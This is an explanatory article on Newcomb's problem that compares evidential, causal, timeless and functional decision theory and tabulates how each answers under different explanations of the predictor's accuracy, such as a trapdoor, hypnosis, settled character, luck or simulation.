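# Evidential and timeless decision theory when nobody knows why the predictor is right

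## What are Newcomb's problem and the rival decision theories?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among available acts. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. It has continued to interest them because two principles that look equally sound lead to opposite answers. One is to choose the act with the best expected result, and the other is to choose an act that does better than the alternatives whatever the world is like.

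### The problem

A person faces two boxes. The open box contains $1,000, and the closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before she arrived, a predictor with an excellent track record forecast her choice, prepared the closed box, and went away. It put the million in that box if it expected her to one-box and left it empty if it expected her to two-box.

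Write M for the prize that may be in the closed box and k for the sure sum in the open one. She can end up in one of four places:

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | M + k = $1,001,000 | k = $1,000 |

The contents of the closed box are fixed before she chooses, and nothing she does can change them. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates this by imagining that the closed box has no back. A friend standing behind it can already see whether it holds a million dollars or is empty, but the friend cannot signal this to her.

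The other stipulation is the predictor's track record. In Yudkowsky's version, the chooser has watched the predictor play a thousand games against people like her and predict every choice correctly. Some of those people one-boxed and some two-boxed. This mix matters because, if everyone had one-boxed, a predictor that always filled the box would have had the same perfect record without predicting anything.

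### Correlation, cause and common cause

The theories disagree about how to interpret the link between a person's choice and the contents of the boxes. Yudkowsky uses a pavement to illustrate the causal ideas needed to understand this disagreement, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning. The season affects how likely it is to rain and whether the garden sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet, which makes it slippery.

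The conditional probability of rain given a wet pavement is the probability one should assign to rain after learning that the pavement is wet. It equals the probability of both rain and a wet pavement, divided by the probability of a wet pavement. Two things correlate when learning about one changes the probability of the other. Correlation is symmetric, so if rain is evidence of a wet pavement, a wet pavement is also evidence of rain.

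Causation has a direction, which we can find by intervening. Emptying a bucket over the pavement does not make it rain, but seeding the clouds to make it rain does wet the pavement, so rain causes the wetness and not the other way round. Rain and sprinkler use are also correlated, because people water their gardens in the dry months, but neither affects the other. The season is their common cause, a third factor that influences both.

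A causal diagram shows all this with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here arrows run from the season to rain and to the sprinkler, from each of those to wetness, and from wetness to slipperiness. No arrow runs directly from the season to wetness, so rain and the sprinkler together "screen off" the season, meaning that anyone who already knows whether it rained and whether the sprinkler ran learns nothing more about wetness from knowing the season.

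The diagram can also be used to distinguish observing an event from causing it. Someone who sees a wet pavement should raise the probability of rain. If she wets the pavement herself, Pearl's method deletes every arrow that leads into wetness, because the water now comes from her bucket and not from the weather. The pavement still becomes slippery, but the probability of rain does not change. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about which of these two calculations a person should apply to her own choice.

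### Evidential decision theory

Both camps agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating it. A utility is a number representing how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities. For an act a with possible outcomes x,

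EU(a) = Σ u(x) · P(x | a),

and the agent picks the act for which this sum is highest. Put loosely, she does whatever she would be most pleased to learn she had done.

Suppose that the predictor is right with probability r, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and that utility is proportional to money. If she one-boxes, the closed box is full with probability r. If she two-boxes, it is full only when the predictor has erred, with probability 1 − r, and she collects k in either case. So

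EU(one-boxing) = rM

EU(two-boxing) = (1 − r)M + k.

One-boxing has the higher expected utility when rM exceeds (1 − r)M + k, which rearranges to

(2r − 1)M > k.

The factor 2r − 1 is the difference between the probability of a full box given one-boxing, r, and given two-boxing, 1 − r. EDT multiplies this difference by the million and compares the result with the certain thousand, so it recommends one-boxing when r > ½ + k/(2M). At the standard payoffs, this threshold is 0.5005. A predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss to meet it, and one with a thousand straight successes far exceeds the threshold. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through the case at 95% accuracy, where one-boxing is worth 950,000 and two-boxing 51,000.

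The threshold is low only because of the payoffs. If the open box contained $500,000, the predictor would need to be right more than 75% of the time for an EDT agent to leave that money behind. If it contained $1 million, no level of accuracy would be enough.

### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the point of reference for both of the theories compared here, since each of them gives an answer that CDT rejects. The CDT agent weighs an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever it cannot influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, one early formulation goes back to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to his fellow philosopher David Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker proposed to replace the probability of a state given the act with the probability that the state would obtain if the agent were to perform the act. Allan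 Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. In the notation of causal diagrams, the rule becomes

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · P(x | do a),

where "do a" means that one first deletes the arrows leading into the act.

In Yudkowsky's diagram of the usual causal analysis of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the chooser's state of mind at 7 a.m. to the predictor, and from there to the closed box. Another runs from her state of mind to her choice at 8 a.m. This common cause explains the predictor's perfect record. To evaluate her options, a causal decision theorist cuts the arrow into the choice, so the box's contents no longer vary with it. If p is her probability that the closed box is full, one-boxing is worth pM and two-boxing is worth pM + k, so two-boxing is better by k for any value of p.

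The same result follows without probabilities. In each column of the payoff table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. An act that does better in every state "dominates" its rival, and it seems perverse to choose a dominated act. Schwarz adds a friend who knows what is in the closed box and has agreed to advise the chooser. The friend will say to take both boxes whether the closed one is empty or full. The chooser already knows this, so she might as well follow the advice without waiting to hear it.

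Dominance reasoning needs a restriction, and everyone in the debate accepts some version of it. Suppose a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as unrelated to whether she studies. The states in a dominance argument must be independent of the acts, but causal and evidential theorists define independence differently. Causal theorists require that the acts not influence the states, which is true of the contents of Newcomb's closed box. Evidential theorists require that the acts carry no information about the states, which is far from true of the box's contents. As Schwarz points out, each side accuses the other of the student's mistake.

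The evidential theorist also replies that one-boxers leave as millionaires and two-boxers do not, and asks what the causal theorist's rationality is for. Causal theorists usually answer that one-boxers found a million waiting for them and then turned down a further thousand. Schwarz compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than people in economy but did not get rich by buying the ticket. Whether that comparison is fair depends on what connects the one-boxer's choice with her million, which the basic statement of the problem does not specify.

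Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. Nozick reported in 1969, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over which answer it was. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Among the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39.0% chose two boxes, 31.2% chose one, and 30.8% were in the category "other", according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The remaining 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

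Specialists favour two-boxing much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online tabulation, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists surveyed favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, though this is a small sample. The survey question was only "one box or two boxes?", with no explanation of how the predictor works, so some respondents who disagreed may have had different predictors in mind.

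### Timeless decision theory and the missing explanation

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) in the same 2010 paper, as an alternative to both older theories. A TDT agent treats her decision as the output of a computation, and chooses as if she were fixing that output wherever it has effects. If the predictor's forecast depends on the same computation, choosing to one-box settles both the forecast and her act, so she one-boxes.

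Nozick describes a being with a long record of correct predictions but doesn't explain its method, remarking only that "one might tell a longer story". Yudkowsky first states the problem with a thousand correct predictions and no method, but his later analysis assumes that the predictor is good at extrapolating what people will decide. In Schwarz's version, a demon scans the chooser's brain the night before. An EDT agent can apparently ignore these details about method, because the inequality (2r − 1)M > k contains only an accuracy and two sums of money. A TDT agent, however, cannot evaluate her options until she has some view about where the output of her computation makes a difference.

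Yudkowsky holds that an unexplained correlation is a sign of an incomplete explanation. If two coins in distant places gave the same sequence of heads and tails for a thousand flips, nobody would accept the match without looking for an explanation. When two variables correlate, he writes, a good explanation should describe an effect of one on the other, or a third factor that affects both. By that standard, a chooser who faces a predictor with an excellent record and an unknown method has an incomplete picture of her situation, but she must still choose.

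The hypotheses open to her about what links choices to contents fall into four groups, labelled here by letter:

- C: the choice causes the contents, for example through a hidden trapdoor that empties the box when someone reaches for both.
- L: the prediction depends on the chooser's reasoning, as it would if the predictor worked through a model of how she thinks.
- G: a common cause, such as a gene, produces both the choice and the prediction by a route that bypasses her reasoning.
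- N: there is no link that will last, because the record was luck or because whatever kept it going has stopped.

The first three can all yield the same accuracy r, so the simple EDT calculation gives the same sum for each. For a TDT agent, L and G are different problems. Under L the forecast varies with the output she is choosing, while under G it was settled by something her reasoning does not affect, so the dominance argument for taking the extra thousand applies again.

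## How does timeless decision theory work out what to do?

TDT distinguishes L from G because it calculates expected utilities from a causal diagram, and the two hypotheses need different diagrams. Yudkowsky first extends the standard diagrams with a node for the unknown result of a calculation, then has the agent treat her own decision as such a result. His argument for the new node starts from the Markov condition, which all causal diagrams must satisfy.

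### The Markov condition

A causal diagram stands for a set of equations. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and a leftover term, usually written u, which covers everything else that affects it. For the wet pavement, u would include water from a neighbour's bucket. The functions are deterministic, so all the uncertainty lies in the leftover terms. The Markov condition requires these terms to be independent, meaning that learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the rest. A diagram that breaks this condition can give wrong probabilities.

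Yudkowsky uses dice to show how this happens. He rolls a die, writes the number on a sheet of paper, and sends sealed copies to two confederates, one in Outer Mongolia and one on Neptune. Each confederate rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. They roll so nearly at the same moment that light couldn't travel from one roll to the other in time, so neither roll can affect the other. Someone might mistakenly draw two separate diagrams, one with an arrow from the Mongolian roll to the Mongolian sum and one with an arrow from the Neptunian roll to the Neptunian sum, and treat the envelopes as leftover factors.

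Since nothing connects the two halves, this diagram implies that the sums are independent. Before either sum is known, the chance that the Neptunian sum is 4 is 3 in 36, or 1 in 12, and according to the diagram it stays the same whatever the Mongolian sum is. But suppose the Mongolian sum is 10. The Mongolian die contributed at most 6, so the number in the envelope is at least 4, and the Neptunian sum must be at least 5, which rules out a sum of 4. The diagram is wrong because the leftover terms for the two sums both contain the number in the envelope, so they are far from independent.

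The fix is to draw the first die roll as its own node, with an arrow to each sum. The sums then correlate as they should, and once you know the number in the envelope, learning one sum gives you no further information about the other. If you don't know that number, learning one sum changes what you expect the other to be, but nothing travels between Mongolia and Neptune. Yudkowsky compares this to sending one of a pair of socks to Proxima Centauri. If you see that the sock you kept is black, you can infer the colour of the other at once, but you have not influenced it.

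This gives a formal basis to his view that a correlation requires one variable to affect the other or both to share a common cause. A diagram with neither implies that the two variables are independent, which the observations contradict. Two unrelated things can also correlate among cases that somebody has selected, as when a predictor's admirers report only its successes, and quantum correlations may not fit any of these explanations. But a person facing Newcomb's boxes cannot leave her choice and the closed box unconnected in her diagram unless she attributes a thousand correct predictions to luck or selection. She can infer from the Markov condition that some connection is missing, but not which one.

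### A node for the result of a calculation

Now suppose each place has a calculator instead of a die. Both calculators will display the product 678 × 987 at five o'clock on Tuesday. Before then, you inspect both transistor by transistor and satisfy yourself that each will multiply the numbers correctly. You don't do the multiplication yourself, but a trustworthy source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You have no reason to favour either, so you give each a probability of one half.

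An ordinary causal diagram has a factory that made both machines, an arrow from the factory to the state of each machine, and an arrow from each state to a display. Once you have inspected the machines, the factory has nothing more to tell you. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, derives what follows for a pair of outputs o₁ and o₂, given the states s₁ and s₂ of the machines:

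P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) · P(o₂ | s₂).

The ordinary diagram therefore gives a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼ that both machines show 669,186, and ½ that they disagree. Nobody who trusted the machines would believe this. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with bets. You might gladly pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, and another $1 for a ticket worth $10 if Neptune shows 669,168. But you would not pay ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if both happen, even though it would be worth $25 according to the ordinary diagram.

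The correlation between the dice sums would disappear after a complete physical inspection, because someone who had examined the envelope and everything that determined the rolls could learn nothing more about one sum from the other. The correlation in the calculator case remains, because you already know the physical facts but not what they logically imply. A being who instantly saw every consequence of her beliefs would not have this uncertainty, but the rest of us do, so our diagrams need to represent it.

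Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the abstract result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Nobody can observe this node directly, but you can find out its value by doing the multiplication, for example on a third calculator or with pencil and paper. In other respects the node behaves like an ordinary common cause. His earlier online summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, has an example in which three slightly unreliable calculators work out 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, we treat all three displays as evidence about the true product, and 56,086 looks like a mistake.

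Altair's version of the example removes the shared factory. Mayan engineers build a multiplying device from cords and pegs, Song dynasty cartographers automate the abacus, and both groups happen to enter the same two factors, 758,439 and 990,452. The two civilisations have had no contact for thousands of years. Even so, if the third digit is odd on the Mayan device, you should be practically certain that it is odd on the Chinese one. The arithmetic explains the match without any shared event in the past. In the diagram, the new node takes the place of a common cause, but it represents a mathematical fact rather than an event.

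People assign probabilities to a die roll already written down and sealed in an envelope, even though the result is fixed. They can do the same for a product, although some statisticians object that a fixed number has no probability. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic can avoid committing to a probability only while the stakes are low. Suppose he has to stake his life either on the product not being 669,186 or on a fair coin landing heads four times in a row. If he is sensible, he will choose the product, and enough choices like this would show that he gives each candidate answer a probability of about one half.

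A more troubling objection is that the diagram seems to show an abstract number physically causing a display to light up. Yudkowsky denies that he means this. He claims that our uncertainty about calculations follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as our uncertainty about causes, so the same diagrams can represent it. That seems right as an account of what to believe about the calculators. But the new arrows have a different kind of support from the arrow between rain and a wet pavement, which we can test by seeding clouds. Nobody can change the product of two numbers to see what happens to the displays.

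### The agent's decision as a calculation

CDT deletes the arrows into an act before evaluating it, which can make the act look uncaused. Yudkowsky points out that people do not believe decisions are uncaused, even their own. Medical researchers know that how ill each patient looked would affect their choice of who gets a new drug, so they improve their experiments by tossing coins to decide instead.

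If a decision is the result of a process, two physical systems might run the same process, just as two calculators might do the same multiplication. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, whose mind runs on a computer, so others can copy it exactly and run it again. When Andy arrives at 7 a.m., the experimenters copy him and his surroundings and see what the copy does when it faces the two boxes. They put the million in the real closed box if the copy one-boxes and leave the box empty if it two-boxes. At 8 a.m. Andy makes his own choice, after hearing the same recorded instructions as the copy.

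An observer could examine Andy completely at 7 a.m. without working out what he will do. She would still expect Andy and his copy to make the same choice, for the same reason she expects the two displays to match. Her diagram therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision process, with one arrow to Andy's choice and another to the copy's. A third arrow runs from the copy's choice to the closed box. Yudkowsky proposes that Andy use this diagram too.

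A causal decision theorist, whom Yudkowsky calls Bob, reasons differently when his own turn comes. Bob has watched a thousand games, and whenever another player takes only the closed box, he correctly expects it to contain a million. But when he considers taking only the closed box himself, he holds its contents fixed. Since he expects to take both boxes and expects the predictor to have foreseen this, he concludes that taking only the closed box would get him nothing. Yudkowsky objects that Bob has abandoned the diagram that worked for everyone else. He also objects that, if the predictor works by simulation, Bob is imagining a world where the same calculation has one result in his head and another in the simulation, which is like imagining that 678 × 987 has different answers in Mongolia and on Neptune.

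Bob could accept the diagram as a description and still refuse to use it to choose. Yudkowsky says that using the diagrams does not commit anyone to his decision rule. The calculator example shows that one output is evidence about another, which evidential theorists already accept and causal theorists can grant. Showing that an agent should choose as though she were setting both outputs requires a further argument.

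### The decision rule

Let D stand for the output of the agent's decision process. CDT intervenes on her physical act, and TDT intervenes on D:

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · P(x | do D = a).

To apply the rule, the agent goes through these steps:

1. She draws a diagram of her situation that includes D and everything that depends on it.
2. She supposes that D has one of its possible values, such as "one-box", and deletes any arrows into D.
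3. She works out the consequences for whatever lies downstream of D, including her own act, any copies of her, and any predictions that depend on how she reasons. Everything else keeps the probabilities it had.
4. She calculates the expected utility, repeats the procedure for each other value of D, and chooses the value that does best.

Altair describes this as running CDT's calculation on a diagram with a different decision node. The 2010 paper states the core of the procedure informally and puts off a full formal version because Yudkowsky wanted to add further steps.

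Suppose the chooser knows that a predictor is modelling her reasoning, and the predictor is right with probability r. The closed box is full with probability r if she sets D to "one-box" and 1 − r if she sets it to "two-box". The expected utilities are therefore rM for one-boxing and (1 − r)M + k for two-boxing, the same as for EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out TDT's successor in *Functional Decision Theory* and work through a case with a 99% accurate predictor, where one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. For Andy, with his exact copy, the figures would be $1,000,000 and $1,000.

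This agent rejects the dominance argument because it keeps the contents of the closed box fixed. In her diagram the contents change with D, so when she supposes that she two-boxes, she must also suppose that the box is probably empty.

Most predictors would not run an exact copy, and Yudkowsky argues that they may not need to. He gives the example of the young Gauss, who worked out that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one. A predictor might similarly leave out whatever makes no difference to the answer. If Andy would decide the same way whether the walls of the room were blue or green, the predictor can ignore their colour.

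When a prediction is only approximate, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's calculation to the prediction and attaches probabilities to it. The arrow points that way because changing how the agent decides would lead the predictor to change its model, but changing the model would not affect the agent. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc and that such diagrams are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics. This is a weakness because any prediction of a human's choice would be approximate. There is also a dispute over when two processes count as the same computation.

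Another odd feature of the rule is that if the agent's decision process is deterministic, it has only one possible output, so all but one of the alternatives she considers are logically impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this but defends the rule on the grounds that she does not yet know which alternatives are impossible, whereas Bob can see the contradiction in the world he imagines. This difference in knowledge matters only if a good decision theory must avoid contradictions that the agent can see.

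Yudkowsky also argues that TDT's predictions are easier to test. A TDT agent who takes both boxes just once, out of curiosity, will find $1,000, as she calculated for that act. If Bob takes only the closed box out of curiosity, he will find a million dollars, though he calculated that he would get nothing. Yudkowsky reports Bob's reply that the proper test is for an outside force that the predictor could not foresee to press the one-box button for him. Bob would then get nothing, as he calculated. In Yudkowsky's experiment the prediction changes along with the decision, while in Bob's only the button press changes. Each side's experiment confirms its own calculation, so the argument from testing doesn't settle which calculation a chooser should use.

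Bob can also lose money on a side bet. Suppose the closed box has been full in 63 of the last 100 games, and a third button takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the closed box is full, returning $500 if it is. If Bob gives the box a 63% chance of being full whatever he does, he will value the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But people who take both boxes find the closed one empty, so he loses his $100. He can avoid this mistake if he knows in advance that he will two-box. The TDT agent doesn't need to know her decision in advance, because her estimate for each option already includes what the predictor would have done.

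### What goes missing with the explanation

All of this assumed that the chooser knew the predictor to be modelling her reasoning. To see what happens when she doesn't, write f₁ for the probability that the closed box is full when she sets D to "one-box", and f₂ for the same probability when she sets it to "two-box". One-boxing is then worth f₁M and two-boxing f₂M + k, so TDT recommends one-boxing when

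(f₁ − f₂)M > k.

This looks like EDT's condition, (2r − 1)M > k, but the two agents get the number in brackets from different sources. The EDT agent can estimate hers from the track record, by counting how often past one-boxers and two-boxers found the box full, without any opinion on why those frequencies are what they are. She must assume that the record applies to her, and she must give each act a nonzero probability because, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, the probability of a full box conditional on an act she is certain not to perform is undefined.

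f₁ and f₂ describe what happens when D varies and everything upstream of it is held fixed. The TDT agent cannot get them from the frequencies in past games, because the same frequencies are compatible with very different values of f₁ and f₂. If a predictor is 99% accurate and the whole correlation runs through an arrow from D to the prediction, f₁ − f₂ is 0.98, and one-boxing is better by $979,000. If instead a gene produces both the choice and the prediction by a route that bypasses D, like the gene in the chewing-gum problem, f₁ and f₂ are equal, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. The table of past games could be identical in the two cases, and watching another thousand games of the same sort would not help the agent tell which case it is in.

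In the notation of *Functional Decision Theory*, EDT takes as inputs a probability distribution P and the agent's observations x, while CDT and the successor to TDT also require a graph G, which is the diagram. Pearl worked out how to infer ordinary causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done the same for graphs that include the results of calculations, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Altair says that someone must supply TDT with a causal network, and that no algorithm yet exists for deciding where to put the nodes for calculations. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky remarks that the stories in philosophical puzzles implicitly provide the causal structure. A story about an unexplained predictor leaves that structure out.

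Until the chooser has a diagram, f₁ and f₂ have no values, so the expected utilities cannot be calculated and TDT gives no recommendation. It does not default to two-boxing, because two-boxing is the answer for a diagram in which the prediction does not depend on D, and she has no more reason to assume that diagram than one in which it does.

Doubt about which diagram is correct is easier to handle than having no diagram. Yudkowsky allows for such doubt with a "gating variable", a node whose value determines which computation the predictor uses. Andy can give some probability to the predictor using a computation that matches his own and the rest to it using one that does not, then average over the two. Yudkowsky says Andy will still one-box if a match has "a significant probability", but does not say how large it must be. To use this method, a chooser who faces an unexplained predictor needs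 a list of possible explanations and a probability for each, and the predictor's track record provides neither.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the theory in 2017 as functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *Journal of Philosophy*) gives the same rule.

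The restatement names the relation that the diagrams must capture. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental similarity does not count as subjunctive dependence. The scribe's calculator and another in Tokyo may both be pink, but if she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

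TDT and FDT can differ over what to do with observations. A TDT agent first updates on what she has seen and then compares outputs. Wei Dai, who took part in the online discussions of TDT, proposed an "updateless" theory that evaluates a whole policy for responding to observations without first updating on what the agent has seen. The Alignment Forum's entry on TDT describes FDT as a general framework that leaves open whether to update first, but keeps TDT's idea that a diagram can treat the output of a decision process like a cause. The difference matters in problems where the agent loses a coin toss and someone then asks her for money. Had she won, the same person would have paid her, but only if she was the kind of person who pays when she loses.

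In the plain two-box problem, the chooser does not see what is in the closed box before she decides, so the theories cannot differ in how they treat that observation. FDT recommends one-boxing there because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor builds a representation of the agent, whether in its head, on scratch paper or in a computer. Without that assumption, the FDT agent, like the TDT agent, does not know whether the prediction depends on the function she is computing.

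## What could explain the predictor's success, and what follows from each explanation?

A TDT agent cannot choose between the boxes until she has some idea of how the predictor works. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) went through the possible explanations. He thought the sensible choice depended on how the predictor had managed to be right every time.

For each item on his list, all three theories recommend one-boxing if a certain difference in the probability of a full box exceeds k/M. For EDT, that difference is d, how much more likely a full box is for one-boxers than for two-boxers. For TDT it is f₁ − f₂, and for CDT it is only the difference that the act itself causes. The threshold k/M is 0.001 at the standard payoffs and 0.1 at Mackie's, so an EDT agent in Mackie's game would one-box only if the predictor was more than 55% accurate.

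### Explanations in which the choice causes the contents

Perhaps the predictor puts the money in every closed box, and a hidden trapdoor removes it whenever someone also reaches for the open box. The predictor would then not be predicting at all, and the choice would causally affect the contents, which puts this explanation in group C. The correlation, the effect of the act and the effect of the reasoning behind it would all be equal, so the three theories agree that she should one-box, and a causal decision theorist can do so without giving up any principle.

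Backward causation is a stranger explanation with the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) explains that it would mean an effect can precede its cause, and that the usual order is only a contingent feature of the world. On this explanation, the choice causes the earlier forecast, and the forecast determines what goes into the box. Leslie (1991) remarks that there would be no paradox if we knew this was happening. A writer in the New Statesman (2025) had assumed that causes must come first, but reconsidered after talking to the philosopher Huw Price, and now thinks the paradox dissolves if quantum mechanics involves backward causation.

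Newcomb himself saw a difficulty for the backward-causation explanation. Suppose the predictor writes a whole number on a slip of paper in the closed box, and the slip is worth a million dollars only if the number is prime. It is hard to see how anyone's choice could determine whether a number is prime. Nozick answered this in his comments on letters from *Scientific American* readers, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). According to Nozick, a believer in backward causation can say that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote down, but not whether that number is prime.

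A predictor who foresees the choice directly is harder to classify. Nozick accepted that if the predictor sees what you are going to do, "there is no problem" and you take one box. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, quotes this remark and applies it to an all-knowing God. Mackie thought such foreknowledge would need backward causation. Craig disagrees because he thinks a choice makes a proposition about the future true without causing anything, and God knows all true propositions. But without a causal link, strict CDT gives no reason to one-box. Craig's defence of one-boxing therefore needs a wider notion of dependence than CDT allows.

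Mackie also considers a game with many rounds, in which the predictor learns from what the player does. Suppose it fills each box if she one-boxed in the previous round and leaves it empty otherwise. One-boxing now costs her k but puts M in the next box, so she should do it as long as another round is coming. This case is like group C, except that her choice affects the next box instead of the one in front of her. In the last round, all three theories recommend taking both boxes. Even EDT recommends this, because she remembers her previous choice and her present one gives her no further evidence about the contents.

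### Hypnosis and character

In another of Mackie's explanations, the predictor is a skilled hypnotist who decides whether to fill the box and then makes the player choose accordingly. The hypnotist's decision is a common cause of the contents and the choice, and it bypasses the player's own reasoning, so this explanation belongs in group G. If she doesn't already know which suggestion the hypnotist gave her, EDT still recommends one-boxing, because one-boxers find the money. CDT and TDT recommend two-boxing, because neither her act nor the output of her reasoning affects the contents. If the hypnosis always works, however, none of this advice can help her. Mackie thinks it would be reasonable to take both boxes if she could, but that she isn't free to.

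A predictor who reads character is more like what most people imagine. The predictor bases the forecast on the player's settled psychological make-up, which later leads her to choose as she does. EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT two-boxing, as in the standard analysis. Mackie thinks that if the psychology is infallible, asking what she ought to do becomes pointless, because her character has already settled what she will do.

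TDT's answer here is disputed. If the predictor works out how someone with the player's character would reason about the boxes, the forecast depends on her reasoning and the case belongs in L. If it has only noticed that impulsive people take both boxes, the case looks more like G. Most real assessments of character would mix the two, and the dispute over whether any of them amounts to running the same computation as the player is a dispute about TDT itself. One can also defend one-boxing here without TDT. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) accept that the player's psychological make-up is a common cause of her choice and the boxes' contents, but still argue that one-boxing is rational.

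If the player still has time to shape her character before the predictor studies it, Mackie thinks she should become the kind of person who takes only the closed box. Even CDT agrees here, because her efforts will cause the predictor to fill the box, which makes this a case of C. But once the predictor has made its forecast, she is back in the case where her character is settled, and CDT tells her to take both boxes if she can bring herself to do it.

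### Luck and fallible predictors

Mackie notes that it would be better still to seem like a one-boxer and then take both boxes. The player might even intend at first to take only the closed box, then change her mind at the last minute. Suppose she knows that she can do this. The forecast tracks her outward behaviour up to the time when the predictor looks, but not her final choice, so for her the case belongs in N. All three theories recommend two-boxing, and she leaves with M + k.

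Several of *Scientific American*'s readers had this plan, and Nozick thought they "gave the predictor too little credit". A flawless record supports him. Any earlier player who tried the plan must have failed, because a two-boxer who found a full box would have counted as an error. Mackie also considers a player who breaks free of hypnosis. If she knew she had done so, she should take both boxes, but a thousand correct forecasts give her little reason to think she is the exception.

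Finally, the predictor may just have been lucky. In that case, nothing connects the choice with the contents of the boxes, so an EDT agent who is sure of this explanation takes both boxes, as agents following the other theories do.

### The player who may be a simulation

A computer could also run a copy of the player to see what it chooses, as the experimenters did with Andy. This is the clearest case of L. EDT and TDT recommend one-boxing, while CDT seems to recommend two-boxing because the real player's act doesn't affect what is in the closed box.

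But how does she know that she is the real player? A good enough copy would have the same memories, see the same boxes and hear the same instructions. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, develop an argument, which they trace back to Aaronson (2005) and Neal (2006) among others, that a causal decision theorist in this position should one-box. If she is the copy, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so one-boxing is better by M. If she is the real player, it is worse by k. With probability s of being the copy, the advantage of one-boxing is

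sM − (1 − s)k.

At s = ½ this comes to $499,500. It is positive when s exceeds k/(M + k), which is 1/1,001 at the standard payoffs, so even a slight suspicion that she is a simulation is enough to make it positive.

Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it runs a simulation of the player and fills the box according to the copy's choice. One school says that finding herself in front of the boxes gives the player no evidence about the coin, so tails keeps its probability of ½ and her probability of being the copy is half of that, or ¼. Another school says that she should count all the players she might be. Tails produces two and heads one, and only one of the three is the copy, so the probability is ⅓. This disagreement is well known in probability, but it doesn't matter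 here because one-boxing is better on both views, by $249,250 on the first and by about $332,667 on the second.

The argument assumes that the copy cares how much money the real player gets. A copy that cared only about its own experiences would gain nothing by filling a box for somebody else. A CDT agent who follows this argument can agree with a TDT agent on this case, but her reasoning is different, as Cooper and colleagues point out. Their CDT agent influences either the forecast or the real choice, and she doesn't know which, while a TDT agent treats her decision as settling both at once.

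She might have grounds for this sort of doubt even if the predictor runs no simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if something in the predictor's mind is bound to act exactly as she does, she should perhaps treat it as a copy of herself. This claim is much bolder, because she would have to believe that she might be a forecast, even though nothing in the predictor's method need have experiences or deliberate.

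### The verdicts

The table assumes that dM is greater than k wherever a lasting link exists, and that the chooser knows which explanation is correct. "One" means one-boxing and "two" means two-boxing.

| Explanation | What links the choice and the contents | Group | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | The choice empties the box | C | One | One | One |
| Backward causation | The choice causes the earlier forecast | C | One | One | One |
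| Learning over rounds | Each choice affects the next box | C | One, until the last round | One, until the last round | One, until the last round |
| Hypnosis | The hypnotist controls both | G | One | Two | Two |
| Settled character | Character leads to both the forecast and the choice | L or G | One | Two | Contested |
| Character she can still shape | Her efforts change her character before the forecast | C, until the forecast | Become a one-boxer | Become a one-boxer | Become a one-boxer |
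| Predictor she can fool | The forecast follows her earlier behaviour but not her final choice | N | Two | Two | Two |
| Coincidence | Nothing | N | Two | Two | Two |
| Simulation | The same reasoning produces the copy's choice and hers | L | One | Two if she is sure she is real; one if s is above 1/1,001 | One |

### Does the problem leave something out?

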